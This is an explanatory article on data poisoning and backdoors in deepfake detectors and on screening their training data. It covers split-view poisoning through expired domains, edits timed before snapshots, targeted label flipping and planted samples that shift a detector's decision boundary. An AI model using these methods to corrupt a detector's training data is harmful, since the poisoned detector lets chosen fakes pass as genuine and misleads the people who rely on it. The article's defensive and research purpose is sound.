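# Data poisoning of deepfake detectors and the screening of their training data

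## Deepfake detectors, their training data and the kinds of poisoning

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with machine learning to pass as genuine. The word joins "deep learning" and "fake". Most research concerns faces. Face replacement puts one person's face on another's head, face reenactment keeps the identity but changes the expression or mouth movements, and face synthesis produces the face of a person who does not exist. The newest video generators produce a whole scene with a speaking person from a text prompt or a single photograph.

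A deepfake detector is a model that classifies a file as real or fake. It learns its rules from labelled examples, usually thousands of videos that other people collected, so anyone who can change the examples can change the rules. Data poisoning means planting, altering or mislabelling training samples to change the trained detector. A filter is a procedure that scores training samples and removes or sets aside the suspicious ones.

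### How a detector works

*Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes GenD, a detector whose steps are typical. It takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a video. A face extractor finds the largest face in each frame, aligns it, crops it with some margin and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. A feature network turns the crop into a list of 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, which is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, turns the list into a probability that the frame is fake. The video's score is the average of these probabilities, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a video counts as fake.

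Training sets the weights inside the network. Each training sample $x_i$ has a label $t_i$, which is 1 for fake and 0 for real, and the detector $F$ outputs a probability $F(x_i)$ that the sample is fake. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[t_i \log F(x_i) + (1-t_i)\log(1-F(x_i))\right]$$

An optimiser makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to lower $L$, which is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are true. Suppose the detector gives a fake face a 0.9 probability of being fake. That face adds about 0.1 to the sum if it is labelled correctly, but about 2.3 if it is labelled "real". The wrong label therefore leads the optimiser to change the weights in ways that lower the score of this face and of faces like it.

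Detectors differ in where their fake training examples come from. The older method, still common, uses fakes included in a dataset. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, Cao and Gong (2021) started with Xception, a network pretrained to recognise everyday objects. They gave it a new output layer to classify images as real or fake, and trained it on hundreds of thousands of real and fake faces.

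A blending-based detector needs no supplied fakes, because its training procedure makes fakes from real faces. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) make two copies of one real face, change the colours or sharpness of one copy, apply a slight shift and resize, and blend the copies through a face-shaped mask. The resulting image shows the same person with the seams and mismatched pixel statistics that a face swap leaves behind. This method avoids errors in supplied fakes but makes the real faces matter more. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoned Forgery Face* that a pattern hidden in a real face can carry over into the fake made from it.

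Current detectors mostly start from a large vision model pretrained on general images, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Meta's Perception Encoder. GenD trains only 0.03% of the model's roughly 300 million parameters and freezes the rest. Such a detector can be trained on different kinds of fakes. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) uses three: supplied fakes, its own blends, and real frames passed through the autoencoder of a video generator. An autoencoder compresses an image and then decodes it, and the decoding leaves faint traces that many generators share. TwinD's stored training set has only 38,211 frames, so 382 bad frames would make up 1% of it.

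### Feature space in a small picture

Feature space is the space of those 1,024-number lists. If each list had only two numbers, every face could be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Real faces would lie along one narrow curved band and a known generator's fakes along another. Most of the sheet would be empty, because most pairs of numbers don't correspond to any face that a camera or generator would produce. The bands are the data manifold, and a dot far from them is an outlier. The classifier separates the bands with a line, called the decision boundary, and labels every dot on one side fake. Training moves the line, and it also moves the dots if it adjusts the feature network.

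Fakes from a new generator may form a separate cluster, possibly on the "real" side of the detector's decision boundary. A mislabelled fake lies among the other fakes but is labelled real. Not every outlier is suspicious, since genuine recordings from an unusual camera can also lie far from the main clusters of real and fake recordings.

### The datasets and the measures

FaceForensics++, from 2019, is still the standard training set. It has 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes, made with two face-replacement methods (DeepFakes and FaceSwap) and two reenactment methods (Face2Face and NeuralTextures). Celeb-DF, whose second version appeared in 2020, contains face swaps of celebrities and serves mainly as a test set. DFDC, the dataset of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, is much larger, with 19,154 real clips of paid actors and 100,000 fakes from eight methods. When Cao and Gong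 tried to split DFDC, they found that its records do not link each fake to the method that made it, which makes it harder to inspect one generator's share of the data.

Later datasets cover more kinds of deepfake. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends Celeb-DF to 22 methods, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes DF40, which covers 40. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws on deepfakes in circulation, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of a checking service had flagged. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) pairs 271 real clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. It is primarily a test set, and the terms of the platform that supplied its commercial clips forbid training on them.

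The simplest measure is the true positive rate, the share of fakes that score above the detector's threshold and are therefore labelled fake. The AUC (area under the curve, which some papers write AUROC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real sample, so 50% is no better than chance. On unfamiliar material, a detector may give low scores to everything. The AUC can then be nearly perfect even though most fakes score below the threshold and are missed.

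A backdoor is a hidden rule activated by a particular pattern, called the trigger, and it needs its own measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test samples carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wanted. Liang and colleagues introduced a second measure, BD-AUC, which is the AUC recomputed after replacing all the real faces in the test set with fake faces that carry the trigger. A BD-AUC of 50% means the trigger has no effect. Near 100%, the detector rates almost every triggered fake as more real than an ordinary fake, and below 50%, it tends to rate triggered fakes as less real. Like AUC, BD-AUC measures ranking, so a high value does not by itself establish that the triggered fakes pass the threshold.

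### Why detectors always need new data

Cao and Gong trained one detector on each of the four FaceForensics++ methods and tested each on all four. The detectors caught 90 to 99% of the fakes made with the method they were trained on, but only 0 to 24% of those made with the other methods, and 7% or less in eleven of the twelve pairings. They still recognised 97 to 99% of the real faces, so they labelled nearly everything unfamiliar as real. Training on more methods did not help. A detector trained on Face2Face caught 3% of the FaceSwap fakes, and one trained on Face2Face, NeuralTextures and DeepFakes caught 2%.

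Those figures are out of date. In 2025, GenD, trained only on FaceForensics++, reached a mean AUC of 91 to 92% across 14 other datasets. A frozen CLIP with a linear classifier on top reached only 76%, and tuning its normalisation layers, a tiny part of the model, raised that to 90%. An AUC and a true positive rate are not directly comparable, but Cao and Gong's cross-method accuracies were only 51 to 61%, so detectors have almost certainly improved.

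However, most of those 14 datasets consist largely of faces blended into real footage, like FaceForensics++ itself. On the deepfakes that Chandra and colleagues collected, three open-source video detectors scored AUCs of 0.50 to 0.63, down from 0.87 to 0.96 on the test sets of their original papers. Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored 44 to 70% on the fully generated clips of DF26. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reported a substantial drop in performance when detectors trained on one generator were tested on seven unseen ones. The demographic mix of the test sets stayed the same, so a change in the people shown probably doesn't explain the drop.

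TwinD, from November 2026, is the best evidence on how well current detectors perform. Yermakov and colleagues tested 15 earlier detectors on 19 datasets. The best averaged 96.2% AUC on the ten datasets of blended fakes, but none exceeded 78.1% on the five in which a generator had synthesised the entire frame. TwinD reached 98.1% on the blended fakes and 95.6% on the fully synthesised frames. It scored at least 88.8% on each of 17 generators absent from its training data.

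Most of the gain came from the training data. When the same team trained the same network on FaceForensics++ fakes alone, it lost 24.4 points on the fully synthesised faces and fell slightly behind the best earlier detector overall. So a detector can now generalise to unseen generators, provided its training set contains the kind of trace that those generators leave. This generalisation remains somewhat fragile, since making the training frames with a different autoencoder lowered the score by up to 27.5 points on a single generator. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) also warns of shortcut learning, in which a detector picks up accidental regularities of a dataset, and notes that rising benchmark scores have not brought matching gains on the deepfakes people encounter in practice.

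Training on newer examples often improves detectors, but the effect varies. After the best of the three video detectors was trained on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024, its AUC on the rest rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Open-source models tuned this way came close to commercial ones, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that the vendors' advantage lies mainly in how they curate their training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD on clips from one new generator at a time. Clips from HunyuanVideo raised its mean AUC across the DF26 generators from 76.0% to 82.3%, clips from Wan 2.2 barely changed it, and clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%.

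Older data also has to stay in the training set. When the GenD team trained only on DeepSpeak v2, a dataset from 2025, the detector did poorly on older fakes. Training sets therefore tend to grow with every important generator, and fewer people have had time to check the newest additions.

### The aims and forms of poisoning

Attackers who poison a training set may have different goals. Some want to make the detector perform worse overall. The simplest method is label flipping, which labels real faces "fake" and fake faces "real". In Cao and Gong's experiments, serious harm required flipping a great many labels.

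Other attackers want the detector to accept one chosen target as real, such as a particular clip or the fakes of one politician, without any special mark on the file. Such an attack may barely change overall accuracy, because the target makes up a tiny part of any ordinary test set or is absent from it.

A detector with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer, usually "real". The attacker can reuse this weakness on any number of fakes. Cao and Gong's trigger was a chessboard pattern in the corner of the face crop, covering 0.1% of the image. Later triggers are much harder to see.

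*Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025) defines two kinds of poisoned sample by whether the label is correct. In dirty-label poisoning, a fake face is labelled "real" or a real face "fake". In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct and the attacker alters only the content, for instance by adding a trigger to real faces labelled "real". This is harder for the attacker because the detector can already predict the label from the face, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

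Even a careful reviewer can often miss dirty labels in deepfake data, whereas a cat labelled "dog" stands out among ordinary photographs. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, the participants, mostly students from technical universities, recognised only 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and took 24% of the real clips for fakes. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker, so a filter that finds a wrong label has not necessarily found an attack. When the lead of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 labelling team rechecked a tenth of the data, the two judgements differed for 6.6% of videos and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were over whether to mark an item "unknown", and outright conflicts between "real" and "fake" stayed near 2% or below.

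Papers differ in how they count the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. Yuan and colleagues poison 10% of one class in a set with equal numbers of real and fake faces, which is 5% of the whole set. Liang and colleagues select 10% of the videos.

Poisoning is distinct from altering a file at test time. An adversarial example, for instance, is a finished deepfake with a carefully computed disturbance added, and it does not change the detector's weights. Cruder methods can work too. When Cao and Gong added random noise of moderate strength to DFDC images, the face extractor failed on at least 80% of them, so the classifier had no input. A fake from an unfamiliar generator may get through without any tampering. Screening the training data prevents none of these failures. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker poisons the data before training and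 must still put the trigger on each fake afterwards. The defender can therefore look for the trigger pattern in both the training set and the files that come in later.

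## Working out who can alter the training data and how much of it

Screening starts with a written list of the routes samples take into the training set. For each route, the person assembling the set notes what an outsider can change and who decides the label. Six routes account for the training data of most detectors.

| Route | What an outsider can change | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|
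| Scraped web media | The file at a web address, or anything on a site that accepts uploads | The collector, often with one label for a whole site |
| Third-party datasets | Nothing directly, but a dishonest provider or an intruder can change everything | The provider |
| Crowdsourced uploads | The content and number of files | The uploader, or staff who review the upload |
| User reports | Which files come in, and also the label if nobody reviews the report | The person reporting |
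| Purchased fakes | Nothing directly, but the seller controls every file | The buyer, who trusts the seller's description |
| Pretrained feature networks | Some of the web data behind the network, or the weights file after a break-in | Nobody, since pretraining uses no real or fake labels |

A detector's training data often arrives by several routes. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues update two detectors that start from a pretrained network and older public datasets. Their "real" class is a pool of 155,761 images from news websites and 57,913 from the social media accounts of news organisations. Some of the fakes come from 19 generators, mostly through a paid service. The rest come from fact-checking articles. One model extracts descriptions of AI-generated images from the text, and another picks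 out the matching pictures. The team checked only 300 of the 2,884 fact-check images by hand. The label "AI-generated" was right for 91.95% of those, so roughly 230 of the full set are probably wrong or doubtful. Many of the errors were real photographs reused out of context, so this route mislabels data even without an attacker.

Yuan and colleagues worry most about third-party datasets, because a provider who plants a backdoor can sell the trigger to people who want their fakes to pass as genuine. Cao and Gong describe an attacker who poses as an ordinary social media user when a developer crowdsources faces. Both scenarios are hypothetical. User reports have had less attention, but a coordinated group could keep reporting a genuine clip as fake until the system accepts the label. Deepfake-Eval-2024 selected items that users had flagged but had its own team label them, so a hostile group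 could influence only which items were included.

### How outsiders can reach web data

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user of the dataset has to download the images, sometimes years after the collector looked at them. Some domain registrations lapse in the meantime, and whoever buys those domains can serve any image at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning.

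"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" measured how many images in ten datasets were on expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have taken over at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. About $60 a year was enough for 0.01%. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, and the three oldest were all collections of faces. For these, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.17% of VGG Face, 0.32% of PubFig or 0.61% of FaceScrub. To see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, answering each request with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

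The attacker can't edit the captions or labels, which are fixed in the published list, but this hardly matters for a deepfake detector because collectors usually label a whole source "real". A fake face served from one of the source's addresses automatically becomes a dirty-label sample. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its real images from collections that include Conceptual 12M, one of the ten datasets. An attacker could have bought at least 0.12% of Conceptual 12M for $1,000. The filters in *REALIS* discard 78% of 13 million candidates, but mostly for duplication, poor quality, cluttered composition, text or watermarks, so a good-quality fake might well get through.

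Carlini and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. This matters for detectors such as GenD, which keep nearly all of CLIP's weights frozen. But the experiment used everyday object categories and did not test whether such poison would change a detector's output. If it did, screening the detector's own training set would not reveal the poison, which would be in CLIP's training data.

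An attacker can also poison a dataset built from periodic snapshots of a user-edited site by making edits just before a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but any that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot times were predictable and estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team made no edits, and they expect editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. The same weakness would affect a deepfake detector whose developer collects user uploads on a fixed, public schedule.

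After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, published a SHA-256 hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file is altered. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

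### Known incidents

An intruder who has the developer's own credentials does not need expired domains to alter the training data. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, contained code that stole Azure and GitHub credentials when Python started, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). In June, someone had failed to replace credentials that were already compromised, according to *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Both incidents concerned software, but a stolen cloud credential may also give an intruder access to the storage that holds the training set, and with it the access described in every row of the table. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets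 and saved models can also lead to the execution of malicious code.

There appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning a deployed deepfake detector. Carlini and colleagues searched for past split-view poisoning by looking for domains that had changed both owner and images. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none, though they inspected only a few thousand domains closely. The nearest documented failure of deepfake detectors was accidental. The AI Incident Database's *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South* describes tools that performed worse on non-Western material because their training data favoured English speech and Western faces.

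The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because the victims of a backdoor may never notice it. Still, a defender with limited time should probably expect accidental errors to outnumber planted ones.

### Generated images in the "real" class

The most likely accident is that a scraper collects AI-generated images and labels them as real. *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022), an early study of such contamination, replaced real images in standard datasets with ones from Stable Diffusion and found that models trained on the mixture did worse. Those models had ordinary tasks such as recognising objects, where a generated picture of a dog is still correctly labelled "dog", whereas the same picture would be mislabelled in a detector's real class.

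How common this is depends heavily on the source. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) found generated faces in 0.052% of about 15 million Twitter profile pictures. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), Yang, Singh and Menczer estimated that at least 0.021 to 0.044% of active accounts used such faces, counting only those from an older family of generators. Both figures are old and may be too low. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery, most of it photorealistic, in about 25% of top search results on TikTok and 4.9% on Instagram. Search results aren't a random sample of uploads, but they are what a scraper that works through search would collect. Of these sources, Adobe Stock, a stock photo site, had the highest share. According to a count reported in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock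 Are AI-Generated* (2025), the site offered 313 million AI images and 342 million photographs in April 2025, making AI images 48% of the total.

None of these figures covers news photographs, which Pantsios and colleagues use as real images. Their query leaves out articles about AI-generated content, but it can't exclude a generated illustration in an article on another subject. The next step could make this problem worse, because the pipeline matches each fake with the most similar images from the real pool so that the detector can't learn to separate the classes by subject. If a news site had published the same fake without comment, that copy would be the closest match, and the training data would contain the same picture under both labels. Comparing the real pool with the known fakes before matching would catch such copies.

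An old list of addresses is a safe alternative only if the files are old too. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again within a year of its release, around 180 million images had changed, mostly for apparently innocent reasons. For a new source, the defender can trace the origin of a random sample. If all 300 images in a sample are genuine, the defender can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the source is generated. That is enough to rule out another case like Adobe Stock, but 300 images is too small a sample to distinguish a share of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

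### Writing the budget as a share and as a count

An attacker's budget is the most data they could plausibly change through a given route. A percentage alone doesn't show how much work that takes. Cao and Gong's largest training set has roughly 933,000 faces, so poisoning 5% of it means altering about 47,000 images. An attacker who supplies whole videos needs far fewer uploads than the number of images suggests. Ten per cent of the 720 real training videos in FaceForensics++ is 72 videos, which one person could upload in an afternoon, and at about 510 face crops per video they yield some 37,000 images.

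| Budget | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong's largest set | 5% of faces | about 47,000 faces |
| FaceForensics++ real training videos | 10% of videos | 72 videos, about 37,000 faces |
| Expired domains for $1,000, FaceScrub | at least 0.61% | about 600 images |
| Expired domains for $1,000, LAION-400M | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 images |
| Swapped images in Carlini and colleagues' CLIP model | 0.00025% | 1,000 images |

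The number of files an attacker can alter and their share of the training set also change differently as the set grows. A contributor with one account can add a fixed number of files, and their share shrinks as the developer adds trusted samples. Lapsed domains make up a roughly constant share of a scraped list, so a longer list from the same kinds of sites gives the attacker more images to alter. It isn't clear whether the number or the share decides if an attack works, and the answer may differ between attacks. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) describes a 2025 study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which found that about 250 documents can backdoor a language model almost regardless of its size. Nobody seems to have shown the same for deepfake detectors.

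The list should also give the share of the group that the attacker is targeting. Pantsios and colleagues use at most 305 images per generator, so 30 mislabelled files would be about 10% of one generator's images but only 0.6% of the 5,439 images from all 19 generators. A useful entry would therefore be something like "up to 30 images, 10% of this generator's images, 0.6% of all generated images".

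### Controls at intake

A content hash protects a file from later changes but can't establish that the file was originally genuine. Strict hash checks also discard many images from old web datasets. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the available images, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded them. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a different image that passes. If a developer may legally store the files, it is better to keep copies from the day of collection and hash those.

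A source cap limits how many samples one account, domain or supplier can contribute. If the attacker controls the sources in a set $A$, source $s$ offers $n_s$ samples and the cap is $c$, the number of poisoned samples is at most

$$B = \sum_{s \in A} \min(n_s, c)$$

The 25 news accounts that Pantsios and colleagues follow supply an average of about 2,300 images each. With a cap of 500 images per account, a hijacked account could plant 500 images instead of 2,300. But if every account supplied the same number of images, the hijacked account's share of the social media images would stay at 4%, and the cap would discard 78% of those images. Caps are therefore most useful where a few sources supply most of the images. They also depend on new sources being hard to create, which is true of established news outlets but not of free accounts.

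The provenance record lists where and when the developer obtained each sample, its hash, and who assigned the label and on what grounds. For a fake, it also lists the real file behind it and the generator, which DFDC's records omit. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the labels come from provenance. The developers generated the fakes at about $0.035 each, so all 16,776 cost under $600. At that price, a developer has little reason to accept fakes from strangers for any generator it can run or rent. The real images come from public customer reviews on an online marketplace and are labelled real on the assumption that customers post photographs.

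A second opinion helps when a platform supplies the label. *MIRAGE* (2025) used trained annotators to judge each image independently, and kept only images whose verdicts were unanimous and matched the platform's tag. This removes careless errors, but it doesn't remove a fake that is tagged "real" and fools the annotators. Records of origin are also the natural starting point for a small verified set.

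Splitting by source puts everything from one source into either the training set or the test set. Gushchin and colleagues keep each real image together with the fakes derived from it, and *Explaining AI-Image Detection* splits by product group. The purpose in both cases is to avoid inflated scores, but the rule also helps against poisoning. If a site full of generated portraits supplied "real" faces to both sets, a detector that had learned to accept those portraits would score well on the test, and the error would stay hidden. Copies can still end up in both sets if two sites carry the same pictures, so the developer should remove duplicates before splitting.

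The last control is to wait before using new uploads. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding an English Wikipedia snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Collecting articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, unless attackers keep restoring their edits. Fact-checkers probably need longer to expose a deepfake than Wikipedia's editors need to revert vandalism, so detector data may need a delay of weeks. That conflicts with the need for fresh fakes from new generators. A developer can reduce the conflict by making those fakes in-house straight away and holding back only files from outsiders.

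## Estimating how wrong labels and planted samples move the decision boundary

The same poisoning budget can do very different amounts of damage. When Cao and Gong randomly flipped about a quarter of all training labels, their detector's accuracy fell by four points. In a dissertation described below, flipping at most a few hundred labels, aimed at one person's fakes, nearly always made the detector accept the chosen fake as real. To estimate the harm from a given budget, the defender has to know how each kind of bad sample moves the decision boundary.

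### Flipped labels and the ideal detector

Suppose a detector has unlimited training data and learns exactly what share of the samples at each point of feature space carry the label "fake". Let $p$ be the share that really are fake. With correct labels, the detector makes the fewest errors by answering "fake" wherever $p$ is above one half. Now an attacker flips labels at random, turning a share $a$ of the fakes into "real" and a share $b$ of the real faces into "fake". The share labelled "fake" becomes

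$$q = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

and the detector, which has only the labels to go on, answers "fake" wherever $q$ is above one half.

If the attacker flips both classes at the same rate $r$, this simplifies to $q = (1-2r)p + r$. For any $r$ below one half, $q$ crosses one half exactly where $p$ does, so the ideal boundary does not move. At $r = 0.3$, 66% of faces are labeled fake at a point where 90% are fake, and 46% are labeled fake at a point where 40% are. The detector becomes less confident but classifies faces the same way. At $r = 0.5$, $q$ is one half everywhere and the labels carry no information.

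In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that neural networks can reach this ideal without filtering, given unlimited data and a training procedure whose estimates converge on the true label shares. They also trained networks on two standard sets of small images with ten classes each, where the theoretical limit is 90% wrong labels. Accuracy fell very slowly until the share of wrong labels was close to that limit.

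A less flexible model, such as a linear classifier on frozen features, may be unable to match the label shares everywhere, and then even equal flipping can shift its boundary. Cross-entropy loss is part of the reason. The losses for the labels "real" and "fake" add up to 1.39 when the detector answers 0.5 but 2.41 when it answers 0.9, so random flips add more loss to confident answers. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns losses for which this total is constant. With such a loss and unlimited data, the best classifier on the flipped labels is also the best on the true ones. The paper defines noise as redrawing labels at random. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels stay the same, so redrawing 50% of all labels flips only 25%.

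An attacker who wants fakes accepted has no reason to flip both classes. If only fakes are relabelled "real", at rate $r$, then $q = (1-r)p$, and the boundary moves to

$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

which is 0.56 for $r = 0.1$ and 0.71 for $r = 0.3$. At $r = 0.5$ it reaches 1, and the detector calls nothing fake. A scraper that collects generated images as "real" has the same kind of effect by accident. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) reaches the general conclusion that, when the two classes have different flip rates, the classifier that does best on the noisy labels is usually not the best on the true ones.

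How much harm the flips do depends on how many faces lie in the disputed zone, where $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.71. Priebe and colleagues give a formula that, for $r = 0.3$, multiplies the lowest achievable error by 2.5. The result is an upper bound on the poisoned detector's error, although they print it as the value the error tends to. At $p = 0.71$ the poisoned detector is wrong 71% of the time and the best detector 29%, a ratio of 2.5, and everywhere else the ratio is smaller. If real and fake faces are well separated, the disputed zone is almost empty and the flips do hardly any harm. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the ideal classifier is unaffected exactly when the most likely label at every point is still the correct one.

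Random one-way flipping also leaves the order of the ideal detector's scores unchanged, because $q$ rises whenever $p$ does. The AUC therefore stays the same while the detector misses more fakes. A defender who knew that 30% of fakes were mislabelled could correct for this by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. This correction no longer works if the attacker concentrates the flips on one kind of fake, because those fakes then also rank lower.

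### Finite data and memorisation

Cao and Gong's experiment shows how far a real detector departs from the ideal. They flipped labels in both classes of their largest training set. The unpoisoned detector had an accuracy of 0.96 on the test faces. Accuracy fell by 0.04 when about 25% of the labels were flipped, and by 0.07, to about 0.89, when 37.5% (some 350,000 labels) were flipped. At 50%, the detector classified every face as real.

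With unlimited data, the loss should in theory have been zero up to 50%. Flipping a fraction $r$ of the labels shrinks the difference in the share of "fake" labels between clearly fake and clearly real faces from 1 to $1-2r$. A detector then needs about $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many samples near the boundary to locate it equally well, which is 4 times as many at 25% and 16 times at 37.5%. Cao and Gong suspect that redundancy protected their detector. This fits the calculation, because FaceForensics++ supplies hundreds of similar frames from each video and random flipping leaves most of them correctly labelled. An attacker who uploads whole videos under the wrong label leaves no correctly labelled frames from those videos to offset the mislabelled ones, so the experiment probably understates the harm from such an attack.

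Cao and Gong's explanation of the collapse at 50% is less convincing. They suspect that the detector learned to answer "real" because the training set had slightly more real faces. But flipping a random half of the labels leaves the two labels about equally common. The way they chose the final model may explain the collapse better. They kept whichever version did best on a separate validation set, which also had slightly more real faces. They describe flipping only training labels, so the validation labels were presumably correct, and among versions that had learned nothing, one that always answered "real" would have scored slightly higher.

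A large network can also memorise wrong labels one by one, which is a more serious departure from the ideal. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which networks reached zero training error on completely random labels and then failed on new data. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied the effect of memorising errors confined to one subgroup. They trained a network to separate animals from objects in 50,000 small photographs and labelled 30% of the cats "object", which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They continued training until the network reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

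On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, although it had never been given the label "cat". Its classification of other animals was largely unaffected. An ideal classifier would have classified nearly all cats correctly, because 70% of their training labels were correct. The memorising network instead reproduced the mixture of labels it was trained on.

Nakkiran and Bansal's result suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a detector trained until it fits every training label will wrongly accept about the same share of a generator's fakes as were mislabelled in training. If a tenth of one generator's training images are labelled "real", such a detector would miss about 10% of that generator's fakes, while its average accuracy over many generators would hardly change. This extrapolates from an experiment on mislabelled cat images, though the setup is close.

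Cao and Gong's detector was much closer to the ideal. If it had memorised every label, flipping 25% of them should have made it wrong about 25% of the time, but it was wrong only about 8% of the time. Choosing the version that did best on correctly labelled validation data probably helped. Priebe and colleagues cite earlier work in which correct labels had the most influence early in training and wrong ones had more later, so stopping at the right time avoids much of the memorisation.

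A poisoned validation set can spoil this protection, depending on which labels the attacker changes. If the attacker flips labels in both classes at rate $r < 1/2$, a version with true accuracy $A$ has a measured accuracy of $(1-2r)A + r$, so the best version still scores highest. If the attacker relabels only fakes, the measured accuracy is biased towards versions that miss fakes.

Targeted attacks need far fewer flipped labels. In *Defeat data poisoning attacks on facial recognition applications*, Russell (2021) reports success rates above 99% in most cases against detectors trained on FaceForensics++. According to a later dissertation by Murphy, Russell relabelled 50 to 250 fakes that used the same source face as the target, trained each detector on only one generator's fakes, and repeated the attack seven times. These narrow training sets probably made the attack easier, but Cao and Gong's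 conclusion that an attacker must flip more than 40% of the labels still holds only for random flips meant to lower overall accuracy.

### A worked example with one feature

Planted samples can move a boundary even when nobody flips an existing label. Suppose a detector scores equal numbers of real and fake faces on one feature. Each class's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for real faces and 3 for fakes. The detector places its boundary midway between the average scores of the two labelled classes, which is 1.5 with clean data. It misses the 6.7% of fakes that score below 1.5.

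If an attacker plants samples at score $v$ until they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the "real" class, the average of that class moves from 0 to $\varepsilon v$ and the boundary moves to

$$\frac{3 + \varepsilon v}{2}$$

| Training data | Boundary | Fakes missed | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 30% of the labels in both classes flipped | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
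| 30% of fakes relabelled "real" | 1.85 | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| A tenth of the "real" class planted at 6 | 1.8 | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| A tenth of the "real" class planted at 2.5 | 1.625 | 8.5% | 5.2% |

Flipping labels in both classes brings the two class averages closer together but doesn't move their midpoint. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that such flips also leave the decision boundary of a related classifier unchanged, however many features it uses.

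The samples planted at 6 do the most damage per sample, but they are easy to find because only about one real face in a billion would score that high. About one real face in 160 scores 2.5 or more, so a sample planted at 2.5 looks like a slightly unusual photograph, and a filter strict enough to remove it also removes some legitimate data. Samples at 2.5 have a weaker effect, however. To move the boundary to 1.8, they would have to make up 24% of the "real" class, compared with 10% for samples at 6.

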